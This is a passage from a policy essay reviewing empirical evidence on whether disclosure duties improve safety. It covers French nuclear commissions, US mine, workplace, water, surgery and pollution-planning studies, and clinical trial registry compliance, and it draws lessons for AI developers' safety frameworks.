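The 2017 estimates are better described as showing "little or no" effect than "none", because uses of safeguard systems did fall. Bizet and colleagues called this effect small, but it is large relative to how rare these events are. Taken literally, the estimate implies that another 7,500 euros or so would eliminate them. That is hard to believe, and the whole sample contains only about 50 such events, so a handful of them could have produced the result.

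The other safety estimates are also too imprecise to show a benefit or rule one out. Output lost to unexpected stops fell by about 1% of its average for each extra 1,000 euros, a change proportionally as large as the rise in declarations, but this fall could be due to chance.

### Why the reading changed

In an early conference abstract, Bizet had reported almost the opposite. An extra 30,000 euros for a commission seemed to reduce declared events by about one per reactor per year, which Bizet took as evidence of greater safety. That conclusion follows if the money also made managers more honest, because they would then have declared a larger share of events, and the true number must have fallen by at least as much as the declared number.

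By 2017 the estimate had changed sign, so the same logic supported a different conclusion. Greater care would leave managers with fewer events to declare, so a rise in declarations would, if anything, understate the improvement in honesty. The interpretation depends on whether declarations rose or fell, which depends on how the researchers account for the plant's influence on the budget. In the 2017 data, larger budgets are associated with fewer declarations until the researchers apply their instrument.

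The use of an instrument does not fully explain the reversal, because the early analysis also relied on shocks to departments' finances. The choice of instrument also seems to have changed. *Comment on "Fostering nuclear safety through local monitoring"* (Chabé-Ferret, 2017), a conference discussion from that June, describes an instrument based on the number of green party candidates. The main conclusion has been stable since 2017, but it deserves less confidence than the final wording suggests, because an earlier result pointed the other way.

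### How far the French result can be trusted

Chabé-Ferret's main worry was that departments might give more money to commissions that watch large, old plants. Such plants probably have more events, so budgets and declarations would rise together even if scrutiny had no effect. The October 2017 draft largely addresses this by comparing each reactor with itself across years, since a plant's size and design do not change from year to year. The estimated effect on declarations stays positive, but its 95% confidence interval is from just below zero to about 0.28 extra declarations per 1,000 euros of budget.

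Even that range may be too narrow, because reactors at the same site share a commission, so there are at most 112 different budget figures (14 commissions over eight years). The result also disappears or changes sign when the economists measure budgets proportionally, so that an increase from 10,000 to 20,000 euros counts the same as one from 50,000 to 100,000.

The instrument, a department's error in forecasting its revenue, also has a weakness. Kerveillant points out that the Nord-Cotentin council receives money from the nuclear industry. If a plant's payments partly explain the error, then the error is related to what happens at the plant.

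A commission's budget is a rough measure of its scrutiny because one commission may spend the money on newsletters and another on radiation experts. Some of the most valuable scrutiny also costs nothing. In Nord-Cotentin, commission members included retired nuclear workers and scientists who could process hundreds of reports, and their motivation rose and fell for reasons unrelated to funding. Bizet and colleagues also counted meetings, publications and expert studies. They tentatively suggested that commissions influenced managers more by investigating than by communicating with the public, but cautioned that this evidence was weak. If they were right, a law that only requires publication would not reproduce the French effect.

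The study also compares well-funded commissions with poorly funded ones. It does not compare plants with and without a commission, so it cannot show the 2006 law's overall effect.

Bizet and colleagues could not observe the events that managers failed to declare, so they inferred better compliance from the rise in declarations. Managers may instead have declared borderline events to protect themselves. Staff may also have looked harder for faults, a possibility the economists acknowledged by offering "transparency" as a more cautious term than "compliance". Looking harder for faults would change how people run a plant, and would be more useful than just declaring events they previously left undeclared.

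The state-controlled utility EDF owns every French nuclear plant. This makes the plants easier to compare, but EDF could respond to pressure at one site by changing its instructions at all of them, and a comparison between plants would not detect that response. The study also provides little evidence about pressure from customers or investors, since French plant managers do not compete with one another for either.

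None of the events in the data was a severe accident. ASN and EDF estimate how much each event added to the probability of a core meltdown, so the events are relevant to catastrophic risk, but their number may not rise and fall with it. Reliability is also an imperfect measure of safety. A manager who prolongs a shutdown to replace a doubtful valve is being careful, but the lost output makes the plant appear less safe in the statistics.

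Automatic shutdowns have a further drawback as a measure of the effect of scrutiny. They stop production, which makes them impossible to hide but also gave EDF a strong reason to prevent them already, so scrutiny had little room to add to it. A large reactor that stops loses about 1.2 million euros a day, according to Lorino (2024), in *Gouvernance de la sûreté nucléaire en France*, so an average commission's yearly budget equals about one hour of lost production. Publicity might do more about hazards that do not interrupt production, but managers can also leave those out of the record most easily.

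### Inspectors and profits at American reactors

American plants have inspectors on site every day. The federal regulator, the NRC, has about 150 resident inspectors, who visit control rooms, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the plant has fixed known problems. Even so, Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2024), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that plants farther from the NRC's regional office had more safety incidents and employees with less emergency training.

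Distance was only part of the explanation. The NRC assigned less experienced inspectors to remote plants, and Amore and colleagues found that this led to a decline in emergency training. Since the NRC regulates all these plants, the finding suggests that the quality of inspection matters even where the formal rules are the same.

The evidence on training is stronger than the evidence on incidents. Remote plants may differ in other ways, such as how easily they can recruit skilled staff, and the number of recorded incidents can depend on who inspects the plant. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the NRC find out why its regional offices differed in identifying and resolving problems. But if less experienced inspectors overlook more, remote plants should appear safer than they are, and the true gap could be wider than the recorded one.

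Amore and colleagues dropped the higher number of incidents from the abstract of their 2025 revision and focused on inspectors' experience. They estimated that doubling that experience raises emergency training scores by 0.3 percentage points, which they valued at about $1.2 billion a year in avoided revenue losses across the industry. The change in scores is small, and the dollar figure does not measure harm to the public.

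Jonathan Feinstein addressed the problem of missed violations much earlier, in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989). An inspection report lists only the violations the inspector found, so a plant with a clean report may be compliant or just poorly inspected. Feinstein used inspection data to study what leads plants to break the rules and how violations affect safety. Bizet and colleagues consider their finding on compliance consistent with his results, but criticise his method for relying on strong statistical assumptions about unobservable factors.

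More inspection does not always produce more honesty. In a Norwegian field experiment by Kjetil Telle, which Bizet and colleagues cite, penalties such as fines increased self-reporting but more frequent audits did not. Chabé-Ferret reached a similar conclusion from two experiments by Esther Duflo and colleagues. Checking the work of private auditors greatly improved the detection of violations and slightly improved conduct, while additional government inspections had very little effect because inspectors chose their targets badly. Simply having inspectors read more safety plans may therefore achieve little.

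Profit incentives can change safety without any new disclosure. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman studied American reactors before and after the deregulation of electricity markets, using automatic shutdowns as one measure of safety. She found that safety did not deteriorate and that some measures improved, although many people had feared that owners in a competitive market would neglect it. An owner who sells power at market prices loses income whenever a reactor stops unexpectedly, and so has a financial reason to prevent the faults that cause shutdowns.

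This incentive is weaker for a fault that does not interrupt production but could contribute to a disaster years later, so the French and American results are compatible. Managers seem to respond to the kind of pressure they face, avoiding lost output in a competitive market and concealment under a well-funded local commission.

### Whether honest reports make reactors safer later

Even if scrutiny had no immediate effect on safety, better reporting could reduce danger later. If one plant declared a faulty pump, EDF could check the same model at its other plants. This is one of the main purposes of the French reporting system, and according to ASN (2024), each significant event is analysed individually. French reactors share a few standard designs, so a lesson from one should often apply to many.

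When Bizet and colleagues presented their results in June 2017, they relied on this argument to suggest that transparency could benefit safety through learning. They did not test it, and their method could hardly have done so. To isolate the effect of each commission, they removed every change that affected all the reactors in a given year. If one plant's honest report made the whole fleet safer, their estimates would not include that benefit.

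According to EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022* (2022), the average number of automatic shutdowns fell by a factor of four over twenty years, to 15 across the entire fleet in 2022. The decline is encouraging, but its cause is unclear. EDF credits its own efforts. Shared lessons may have contributed, but so might better equipment, training or the wish to avoid lost production, and the twenty-year period began before the 2006 law. A more convincing test would be to track individual faults and check whether other plants fixed them sooner when the first plant reported promptly.

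Local commissions can contribute to this learning only if they understand what they receive. Since March 2016 they have been able to read the technical opinions that a separate public institute, the IRSN, wrote for the regulator, ASN, except on defence matters. In May 2024 the National Assembly voted by 260 to 259 to merge the two bodies from January 2025. Lorino argues that expert reports are easy to publish when one organisation sends them to another, and worries that the reform leaves future public access unclear. If the merged body published less of its technical advice, residents would still hear about incidents but would find it harder to judge whether the operator had explained them properly.

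## Natural experiments in mines, workplaces, water supply and chemical plants

Researchers who study American water suppliers can use data on nearly 64,000 health violations at 46,900 suppliers over twelve years, whereas the economists who studied French reactors had only about 50 uses of safeguard systems. Mines, factories and building sites also have many accidents and violations, and lawmakers or regulators changed the disclosure rules for them on known dates. The new rules often applied to only some sites, so researchers can compare those sites with the rest. Nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals mostly lack this combination of many sites, frequent harms and rules that treat similar organisations differently.

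*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) is a simple example of the usual method, "difference in differences". After suppliers with more than 500 customers had to publish their violations, their average number of violations per year fell by 0.023. At matched smaller suppliers, which faced a weaker duty, it rose by 0.016. The estimated effect is the gap between the two changes, or 0.039 fewer violations per supplier per year. Comparing the changes removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, but it assumes that they would have followed the same trend without the law.

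### Publicity for violations that inspectors had already found

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a clause to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about financial reform. The clause requires mine owners that file reports with the stock-market regulator, the SEC, to list serious safety violations in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the owner must also announce it within four business days. All of this information was already public, because the mine safety regulator had posted its inspection results online since 2000, typically within a day.

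*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared about 2,700 mines whose owners had to publish safety records with about 23,500 whose owners did not. In the first group, citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the second. Coal output per hour worked also fell, by about 7%, which raised labour costs by roughly 0.9% of revenue. The fall in productivity suggests that managers changed how people worked and accepted higher labour costs as a result.

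The fall in citations does not seem to be due to inspectors becoming more lenient once a serious citation would reach investors. Lenient inspectors would probably have recorded some serious violations as minor ones, which owners did not have to disclose, but minor violations fell too. The injury figures are even harder to dismiss, because they cover only injuries that killed or permanently disabled a worker or led to at least a week's absence.

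The main weakness is that the disclosure law applied only to public companies, which may have reacted more strongly than other mine owners to the disaster itself. To test this, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 safety law that followed earlier fatal accidents but covered all mines, and found that mines owned by public companies responded to it much as other mines did. This weakens the concern but doesn't rule it out, because Upper Big Branch killed twice as many people as the accidents behind the 2006 law.

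Investors appear to have noticed imminent-danger orders only once the law made companies announce them, although the regulator already published the orders on its website. A company's share price fell by 0.4% on average after it announced such an order, and by about 2% after its first such announcement. Before the law, share prices showed no detectable reaction to the orders. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that aim to invest responsibly. However, the price results are statistically weak, and about three-quarters of the companies never had to announce such an order. Senior managers also had to certify the new reports, which may have drawn their attention to safety every quarter regardless of how investors reacted.

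Workplace safety offers a cleaner comparison. In May 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told most of its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. OSHA did not announce the thresholds, so employers could not aim to stay just below them. A workplace fined $41,000 was therefore probably similar to one fined $39,000, except that it was more likely to appear in the local newspaper.

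Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this threshold to study how other employers reacted. According to Johnson's 2017 draft, regional offices often ignored the rule, so fines just above the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. After such fines, inspections of businesses in the same sector within 5 kilometres found 0.45 fewer violations on average. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations for each press release, a fall of 73%. Johnson's draft also reports fewer inspections triggered by deaths or multiple hospitalisations, although these were rare and the estimate is less certain.

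The published article concludes that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release, but the figure in the draft was 40 or more. The difference seems to come mainly from how many neighbouring workplaces the calculation includes. The draft counted about 20 inspections within 5 kilometres, while Johnson later told Safety+Health that there were about 311 within 31 miles (50 kilometres). The evidence that publicity improved compliance is therefore more reliable than either estimate of how many inspections would match one press release.

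Johnson found improvements where unions were strong and none where they were weak, probably because organised workers could use the news to demand safer conditions. Neighbouring workplaces also reduced violations that the press release had not mentioned, so they were not just preparing for a crackdown on the violations it named.

In both cases, inspectors rather than the company identified the violations, and some of the people who read about them could penalise the company. When a developer publishes its own safety plan, there is no independent finding, and in most cases readers cannot penalise the developer.

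### Fewer violations and cleaner water

A 1996 law required American water suppliers to produce an annual report for their customers that disclosed any violations of drinking water standards. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers had to mail them the report. Those with 501 to 9,999 had to publish it, for example in a local newspaper, and smaller ones only had to provide it on request.

Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Those that had to mail their reports reduced total violations by 30% to 44%. According to the Transparency Policy Project, their severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%.

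The later national study by Baker and colleagues found an effect of similar size, with health violations falling by about 33% among suppliers with more than 500 customers, but mailing had no consistent additional effect. The reduction appeared in the first year and remained stable through 2001, when the data end. This is evidence against the idea that organisations respond to a disclosure duty only while it is new.

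In one version of the analysis, the effect disappears when the economists leave out suppliers with more than 10,000 customers, so the larger suppliers may account for much of it. The federal database is also incomplete, because states correctly report only about 76% of health violations to it.

A bigger concern is that suppliers test their own water. Earlier research in Massachusetts, which Baker and colleagues cite, found that some suppliers chose their samples to avoid recording a violation. Checking for this nationally would have required paper records from more than 46,000 suppliers. Baker and colleagues could test for another tactic, adding disinfectant to kill microbes but creating more by-products that may cause cancer. They found no increase in by-product violations, but regulators tracked only one family of by-products at the time.

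It is also unclear why suppliers responded. Customers could not switch suppliers, and the effect did not vary with local income or voting patterns. Baker and colleagues therefore thought that operators had probably learned from preparing the reports and improved their processes. But suppliers already had to report violations to the government, and the small suppliers used for comparison also had to prepare reports. If writing the report were enough, the small suppliers should have improved too. Operators may have wanted to avoid publishing bad news, a motive that would not depend on their customers' income.

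### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons knew things about their patients that the data did not include. Surgeons could therefore improve their published results by operating better or by turning away patients who seemed likely to die.

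*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in the two states with those elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. It followed people admitted with heart attacks, whether or not they had surgery, because hospitals have little control over which heart attack patients arrive. After publication began, the patients who received bypasses were healthier on average than before, judging by their hospital care in the previous year. Hospitals performed more bypasses, but the increase was entirely among healthier patients.

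Outcomes worsened for sicker patients. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital in the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Repeat heart attacks also became more common, and deaths rose in one version of the analysis.

Among patients who had surgery, death rates within a year fell by about one percentage point, in line with earlier studies that had praised New York's scheme. Dranove and colleagues attributed the fall to the change in who received surgery. The published figure improved even though many of the people it was meant to help were worse off.

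They cautioned that their data covered only the first few years, and that publication might still improve surgery in the long run. One benefit was already visible, as more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals. The harm also depended on surgeons being able to choose their patients, which a mine or water supplier cannot do in the same way. But an AI developer that must publish test results may have a similar choice if it can decide which tests to run.

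### State laws that required factories to plan

The mine, workplace, water and surgery rules all publicised things that had already happened. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied laws that required plans, so this study is the closest of the group to the question about AI safety frameworks. Fourteen states had passed laws requiring factories to review their production and write plans to prevent pollution, but the laws did not set the methods to use or the reductions to achieve. Bennear compared factories in these states with factories elsewhere, using data on about 31,000 factories, and found that toxic releases fell more where the laws applied.

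This is stronger evidence than the Massachusetts survey of factories' own projects, because the comparison with other states gives some idea of what would have happened without a planning law.

The finding supports planning more than publication. In Massachusetts, at least, the public could not read the plans, so public criticism of their contents cannot explain an improvement there. Managers may have discovered cheap ways to waste less, which would benefit the company as well as its neighbours. A factory that finds and fixes a leaking valve saves chemicals, but a developer of advanced AI is less likely to save money by finding that it needs another safety test or should delay a release.

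Federal law already required large manufacturers in every state to publish their toxic releases, so Bennear compared factories that had both a plan and public outcome data with factories that had only public outcome data. The comparison does not show how well a plan works when outsiders can't see the results. California's SB 53 is closer to that situation, because it makes the plan public but exempts incident reports from the public records law.

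The abstract of the study gives neither the size of the reduction nor how long it lasted, so it does not establish a lasting benefit. A larger fall in the early years could reflect any of three effects of planning. Suppose a factory releases 100 tonnes a year, and its first plan identifies savings that cut this to 80. If releases stay at 80, the benefit lasts even without further improvement. If similar factories without plans reach 80 five years later, the law has only brought the reduction forward. If releases return to 100 once managers lose interest, the benefit was temporary.

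The comparison between states has weaknesses too. A state that passes a planning law may also have stricter inspectors or voters who care more about pollution, and its factories might have improved faster without the law. Comparing changes over time accounts for permanent differences between states, but not for differences in their trends.

The outcome data also have problems. Factories estimated their own releases and had to report a chemical only if they used more than a threshold amount. If the threshold were 10,000 pounds, a factory that cut its use from 10,100 to 9,900 pounds could stop reporting, and its recorded releases would fall to zero although its use had fallen by only 2%. Bennear, then publishing as Lori Snyder, had already examined how these thresholds affect the data, in a paper for a workshop partly funded by the EPA, the federal environmental regulator.

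Planning can also affect the reports because an engineer who measures a process carefully for the first time may discover that the factory has been overstating or understating its releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution-prevention plans, concludes that a regulator's ability to monitor pollution could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether the regulator can verify them. A fall in self-reported pollution is therefore more convincing when someone checks the figures.

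The summary of *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private-Sector Environmental Performance*, by the policy scholar Cary Coglianese, recommends giving these strategies more consideration but warns that they will not always change companies' performance significantly.

### Plan duties compared with outcome duties

The evidence for publishing outcomes is stronger than the evidence for requiring plans. Publicity about violations was followed by improvements in three industries, and serious injuries or accidents also fell in mines and workplaces. The evidence for plans comes mainly from one study of self-reported pollution. But the effect sizes are not comparable, because a 73% fall in violations at nearby businesses and an 11% fall in citations at mines are different measures. None of the studies compares requiring plans with publishing outcomes in the same industry.

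Outcome duties also vary in how easily an organisation can improve its record without reducing harm.

| Duty | Who produced the record | How the record could improve without less harm |
|---|---|---|
| Mine violations in financial reports | Government inspectors | Managers persuade inspectors to downgrade violations |
| Press releases about workplace violations | Government inspectors | Employers conceal hazards during inspections |
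| Water quality reports | Suppliers, through their own tests | Suppliers choose when or where to sample |
| Death rates after surgery | State agencies, from data on hospitals' patients | Surgeons avoid risky patients |
| Pollution-prevention plans | Factories, through estimates of their releases | Factories change the estimate or fall below a reporting threshold |

The most convincing improvements followed the disclosure of records produced by government inspectors. Disclosure did the clearest harm where surgeons could influence their results by choosing which patients to treat. This suggests that a disclosure law should specify what a company must publish, who measures the outcome and how.

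One advantage of plans is that a factory can look for a dangerous valve before it fails, whereas a law that publicises accidents provides no information until one occurs. The two duties can also support each other, because readers can use outcome data to check whether a plan is working, and managers can use a plan to explain what they intend to do about bad results. Bennear's finding comes from this combination of planning and outcome disclosure.

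### From frequent harms to rare disasters

Even in mining, disasters are too rare for this kind of study. Christensen and colleagues cite research that counted five mine disasters in the United States from 2000 to 2014. If the disclosure rule reduced disasters by 13%, as it did injuries, it would prevent about one every 23 years. Researchers could not distinguish that effect from chance within any useful period.

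The Transportation Research Board's caution about near misses applies to ordinary injuries too. Better ventilation can protect miners from everyday exposure and also stop explosive gas from building up. But a manager could cut injuries considerably by preventing falls and crushed hands without making an explosion any less likely.

Frequent harms also give managers feedback. When a water supplier changes its treatment process, it and its customers can see within a year or two whether violations have fallen. A company trying to prevent an event that may never occur gets no such feedback, so it can keep an ineffective plan for decades without anyone noticing.

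The mechanism applies to rare disasters better than the size of the effect. Executives responded when findings about their companies reached people who could penalise the companies, even if the findings were already public. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be publishing independent inspectors' findings about missed tests or security failures where investors, customers and employees would notice them. A framework that a developer writes about itself is a weaker equivalent. The size of the effect carries over less well because even the most serious outcome that Johnson measured, an accident that killed a worker or put at least three in hospital, is far smaller than the 50 deaths or serious injuries that SB 53 uses to define a catastrophe.

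## Drug trial registries: who files, and whether anyone checks

American law often requires the sponsor of a drug trial to register, near the start, what the researchers will measure, and to post the results afterwards. Because anyone can compare the two, drug trials are a better test of plan disclosure than the confidential factory plans in Massachusetts.

Researchers testing a heart drug may record deaths, strokes, blood pressure and a dozen other outcomes, and they are supposed to name one as the main, or "primary", outcome. Suppose the drug is useless and they test ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers who choose the primary outcome after seeing the data can present that lucky result as a success. Publicly registering the primary outcome beforehand lets readers catch the switch.

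A registered trial plan is shorter and more precise than a safety plan, including the REMS plans that manage a drug's risks after approval. If nobody checks whether researchers measured what they said they would, a long safety plan full of judgement calls is unlikely to be checked more closely.

### What sponsors must file

ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, opened in 2000. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 extended the duty to register and added a duty to post results. The law covers trials that give participants a drug, biological product or medical device regulated by the FDA and that have some link to the United States. It excludes the earliest tests (phase 1 drug trials and small feasibility studies of devices) and studies that only observe patients. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and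 colleagues, 2025) puts the law's coverage at under 15% of registered studies that began between 2017 and 2023.

The sponsor, meaning the organisation or person that starts and controls the trial, must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. The entry includes the trial's purpose, design, and primary and secondary outcomes. The registry keeps earlier versions, so a sponsor cannot change the plan without leaving a record.

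Results are due one year after the "primary completion date", when researchers take the last measurement they need for the primary outcome. The duty applies whether or not the product reaches the market and whether the results are good or bad (Foley & Lardner, *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*, 2026). Sponsors seeking approval for a new product or use can delay posting for up to two more years.

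For a decade, it was unclear exactly which trials the Act covered. The government did not publish a detailed rule until late 2016, and the first results under it were due in January 2018.

When a sponsor misses the deadline, the FDA first sends an unpublished "pre-notice" and then a public notice of noncompliance. If the sponsor still has not filed 30 days later, the agency can fine it up to $10,000 a day, a limit that inflation adjustments had raised to $12,103 by 2019. FDA slides also list action on grants, court injunctions and criminal prosecution as possible consequences.

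### Heart trials before and after registration

The most striking evidence that registering trial plans publicly changed research comes from heart disease. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

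Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to make one of those measures the primary outcome, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

Other things changed around 2000 too, and Kaplan and Irvin considered several rival explanations.

| Rival explanation | Relevant evidence | Plausible? |
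|---|---|---|
| Researchers began comparing new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos | 60% of earlier trials and 64% of later ones used a placebo | No |
| Drug companies lost influence | Companies helped fund or supply 23 of the 25 later trials | Unlikely, though earlier articles rarely disclosed such links |
| Journals had previously left disappointing trials unpublished | Nearly all trials of this size reach publication | Unlikely |
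| Newer drugs were weaker | Nearly all the treatments had been studied before, and all had FDA approval | Unlikely |
| Ordinary heart care improved, leaving less for a new drug to add | Heart patients' outcomes kept improving | Yes |
| The institute took more control of trials | It was directly involved in nearly 80% of later trials, while outside researchers had initiated most earlier ones | Yes |

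Kaplan and Irvin did not claim that registration caused the change, and the dates in their data give another reason for caution. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the registry opened, some as early as 1991, so many researchers must have registered trials that were already under way. Registration could still have stopped them from switching outcomes when they wrote up the results, but it cannot have shaped how they designed those trials. It probably explains part of the fall, but the data do not show how much.

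Reporting of psychiatric and neurological drug trials also improved. Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, compared trials behind approved drugs before and after the 2007 Act applied. Of 29 earlier trials without a positive result, researchers left 10 unpublished and published 7 with a misleading interpretation. They published all 6 such trials under the Act, only one with a misleading interpretation. Six trials are too few for a precise estimate, but the change is in the same direction as in the heart trials.

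More honest results can also reduce harm, if doctors act on them. One of the later heart trials, part of the Women's Health Initiative, found that a combined hormone treatment increased heart disease. Kaplan and Irvin cite an economic analysis estimating that the Initiative returned about $140 for each dollar spent, because publication protected women's health. The gain came from doctors and patients using the information, and did not depend on researchers behaving differently.

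### Checking articles against registered plans

Journals are well placed to enforce a registered plan, because researchers need to publish in them and an editor can refuse an article until its authors explain any changes to the plan.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tested whether five leading medical journals used this power. For six weeks in late 2015, they took every trial the journals published and compared the outcomes in the article with those the researchers had specified before starting. They took the specified outcomes from the trial's protocol (its full plan) if a version from before the trial began was public, and otherwise from the registry entry. They counted a change as correctly reported if the article disclosed it. For each misreported trial, they sent the journal a short letter listing the discrepancies.

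The COMPare project checked 67 published trials against their protocols or registry entries and found that 58 (87%) had discrepancies that called for a correction letter to the journal. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

The 87% figure may overstate the problem, because one missing secondary outcome was enough to prompt a letter, and Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the discrepancies changed a trial's conclusions. Fewer articles had the more serious failing of leaving out a planned primary outcome altogether (13 of the 67 trials, or 19%). An earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite suggests that such changes are often not innocent, because in the studies that examined the question, switching outcomes favoured statistically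 significant results in about half of the trials.

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* accepted all of theirs, mostly or entirely as online comments, and *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20 after an average delay of 150 days.

Editors defended themselves in several ways:

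- **Readers can check.** The *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the article with the registry and protocol. That took the COMPare researchers between one and seven hours per trial.
- **There is no space.** Both journals that rejected every letter explained that they lacked room for all the planned outcomes, although their articles had room for unplanned ones.
- **The registry is at fault.** *JAMA* suggested that inaccurate entries were more a matter for the people who oversee registries.
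- **Plans can be wrong.** Editors at *Annals* wrote that specifying outcomes in advance "is not an altar at which to worship", because researchers sometimes have good reasons to change them.

The last argument is sound, but COMPare objected only to undeclared changes. *Annals* also reasonably described registry entries as often vague or out of date. For one *Annals* trial, the COMPare team found three different sets of planned outcomes in two registries and a protocol from the same period. But only 29 of the 67 trials had a publicly available protocol from before the trial began, so for most trials readers had nothing better than the registry.

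*Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) examined late-stage trials published in prominent journals in 2016 and early 2017. In 74% of them, the results in the article differed in at least one respect from those the sponsor had posted on the registry.

The findings from COMPare and the heart trials may be compatible. The heart institute paid for its trials, helped to run most of the later ones and insisted on registration, so someone with authority over the researchers had a stake in the plan. The journals published articles from many sponsors and mostly left the checking to others. Registration let anyone with a few hours find the discrepancies, but when volunteers did so, the journals did not publish most of their corrections.

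### The filing record

Outsiders can check a trial against its plan only if the sponsor files. Because sponsors register trials before they know the results, outsiders can count the missing results. They cannot do this for AI developers' safety tests.

Early audits found very poor compliance. In 2012 Andrew Prayle and colleagues found results for 22% of the trials they thought were due to report. In 2015 Monique Anderson and colleagues found that sponsors had posted results on time for 13.4% of trials that the law very probably covered. Both studies probably understated compliance, because the registry lacked the information to exclude some trials that the law did not cover.

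The 2016 rule made a much better audit possible. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) used the registry's own data to identify all 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors posted results on time for 40.9% of these trials, and posted them on time or late for 63.8%. The on-time share stopped rising in July 2018. Trials sponsored by the American government had the lowest on-time share, 31.4%.

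In its April 2026 announcement *FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Trial Results*, the FDA estimated that 29.6% of the trials that were highly likely to fall under the law and past their deadline had no results on the registry. TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting, notes in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* that a widely used independent tracker put the share at 21.5%.

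| Date of audit or data | Posted on time | Posted at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | – | 22% |
| 2015 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| September 2019 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| 2026, FDA estimate | – | 70.4% |
| 2026, independent tracker | – | 78.5% |

Sponsors may not have become more punctual, despite the steady rise in the last column. The sponsor of a trial that was a month overdue in 2019 has had years to file since then, so the share posted "at any time" tends to rise as trials age. The audits also used different lists of trials. But the rise is large enough that some of it is probably real improvement. Sponsors still withhold a great deal, and the FDA believes they often fail to post negative results, which would make treatments look better than they are.

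European rules have also required results within a year for most drug trials. *Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reports that sponsors met the legal deadline for only 48%, and that the European regulator now plans enforcement measures.

### Ten notices and no fines

DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but they found no fines and no public record of any other enforcement. The agency issued its first formal notice in April 2021. Its *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page later listed eight notices, with no penalty listed for any of them. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency sent two more in October 2026.

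Ten notices in five and a half years is about two a year. In 2026 the FDA thought that sponsors of more than 3,000 trials might not have met their duties, so each of those trials had under a one in 1,000 chance of drawing a notice in a given year. A sponsor that receives a notice has 30 days to file before fines can begin, so one that ignores the original deadline and files as soon as it gets a notice will pay nothing, however late it is.

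The agency argues that enforcement is slow and expensive. Califf and colleagues explain that before it acts, it must gather evidence that the law covers a trial, which can involve confidential documents. Some sponsors no longer exist. Officials therefore concentrate on the trials that matter most to public health or participants' safety. TranspariMED, which wants more enforcement, agrees that the law is badly written and forces officials to search each trial's files. These are good reasons for pursuing only some late sponsors, but they don't explain why the agency has never fined any of them.

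In March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers associated with over 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results or had not completed the registry's quality review. It asked them to comply voluntarily. The agency later told the magazine *Undark*, in a statement that TranspariMED reproduces, that it had used automated email because formal action requires a review of each case. Christopher Morten, a law professor who had petitioned for fines, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive".

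### What moved filing rates

The legal duty seems to have had some effect even without fines. DeVito and colleagues found that many sponsors, especially companies, filed as the one-year deadline approached, which is hard to explain unless the deadline itself mattered. Trials the law does not cover also report results far less often. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that in October 2020 about 90% of these universities' completed trials had no results on the American registry, and American law covered almost none of these trials. The comparison is rough, because British universities differ from American drug companies in many ways and may have published their results elsewhere.

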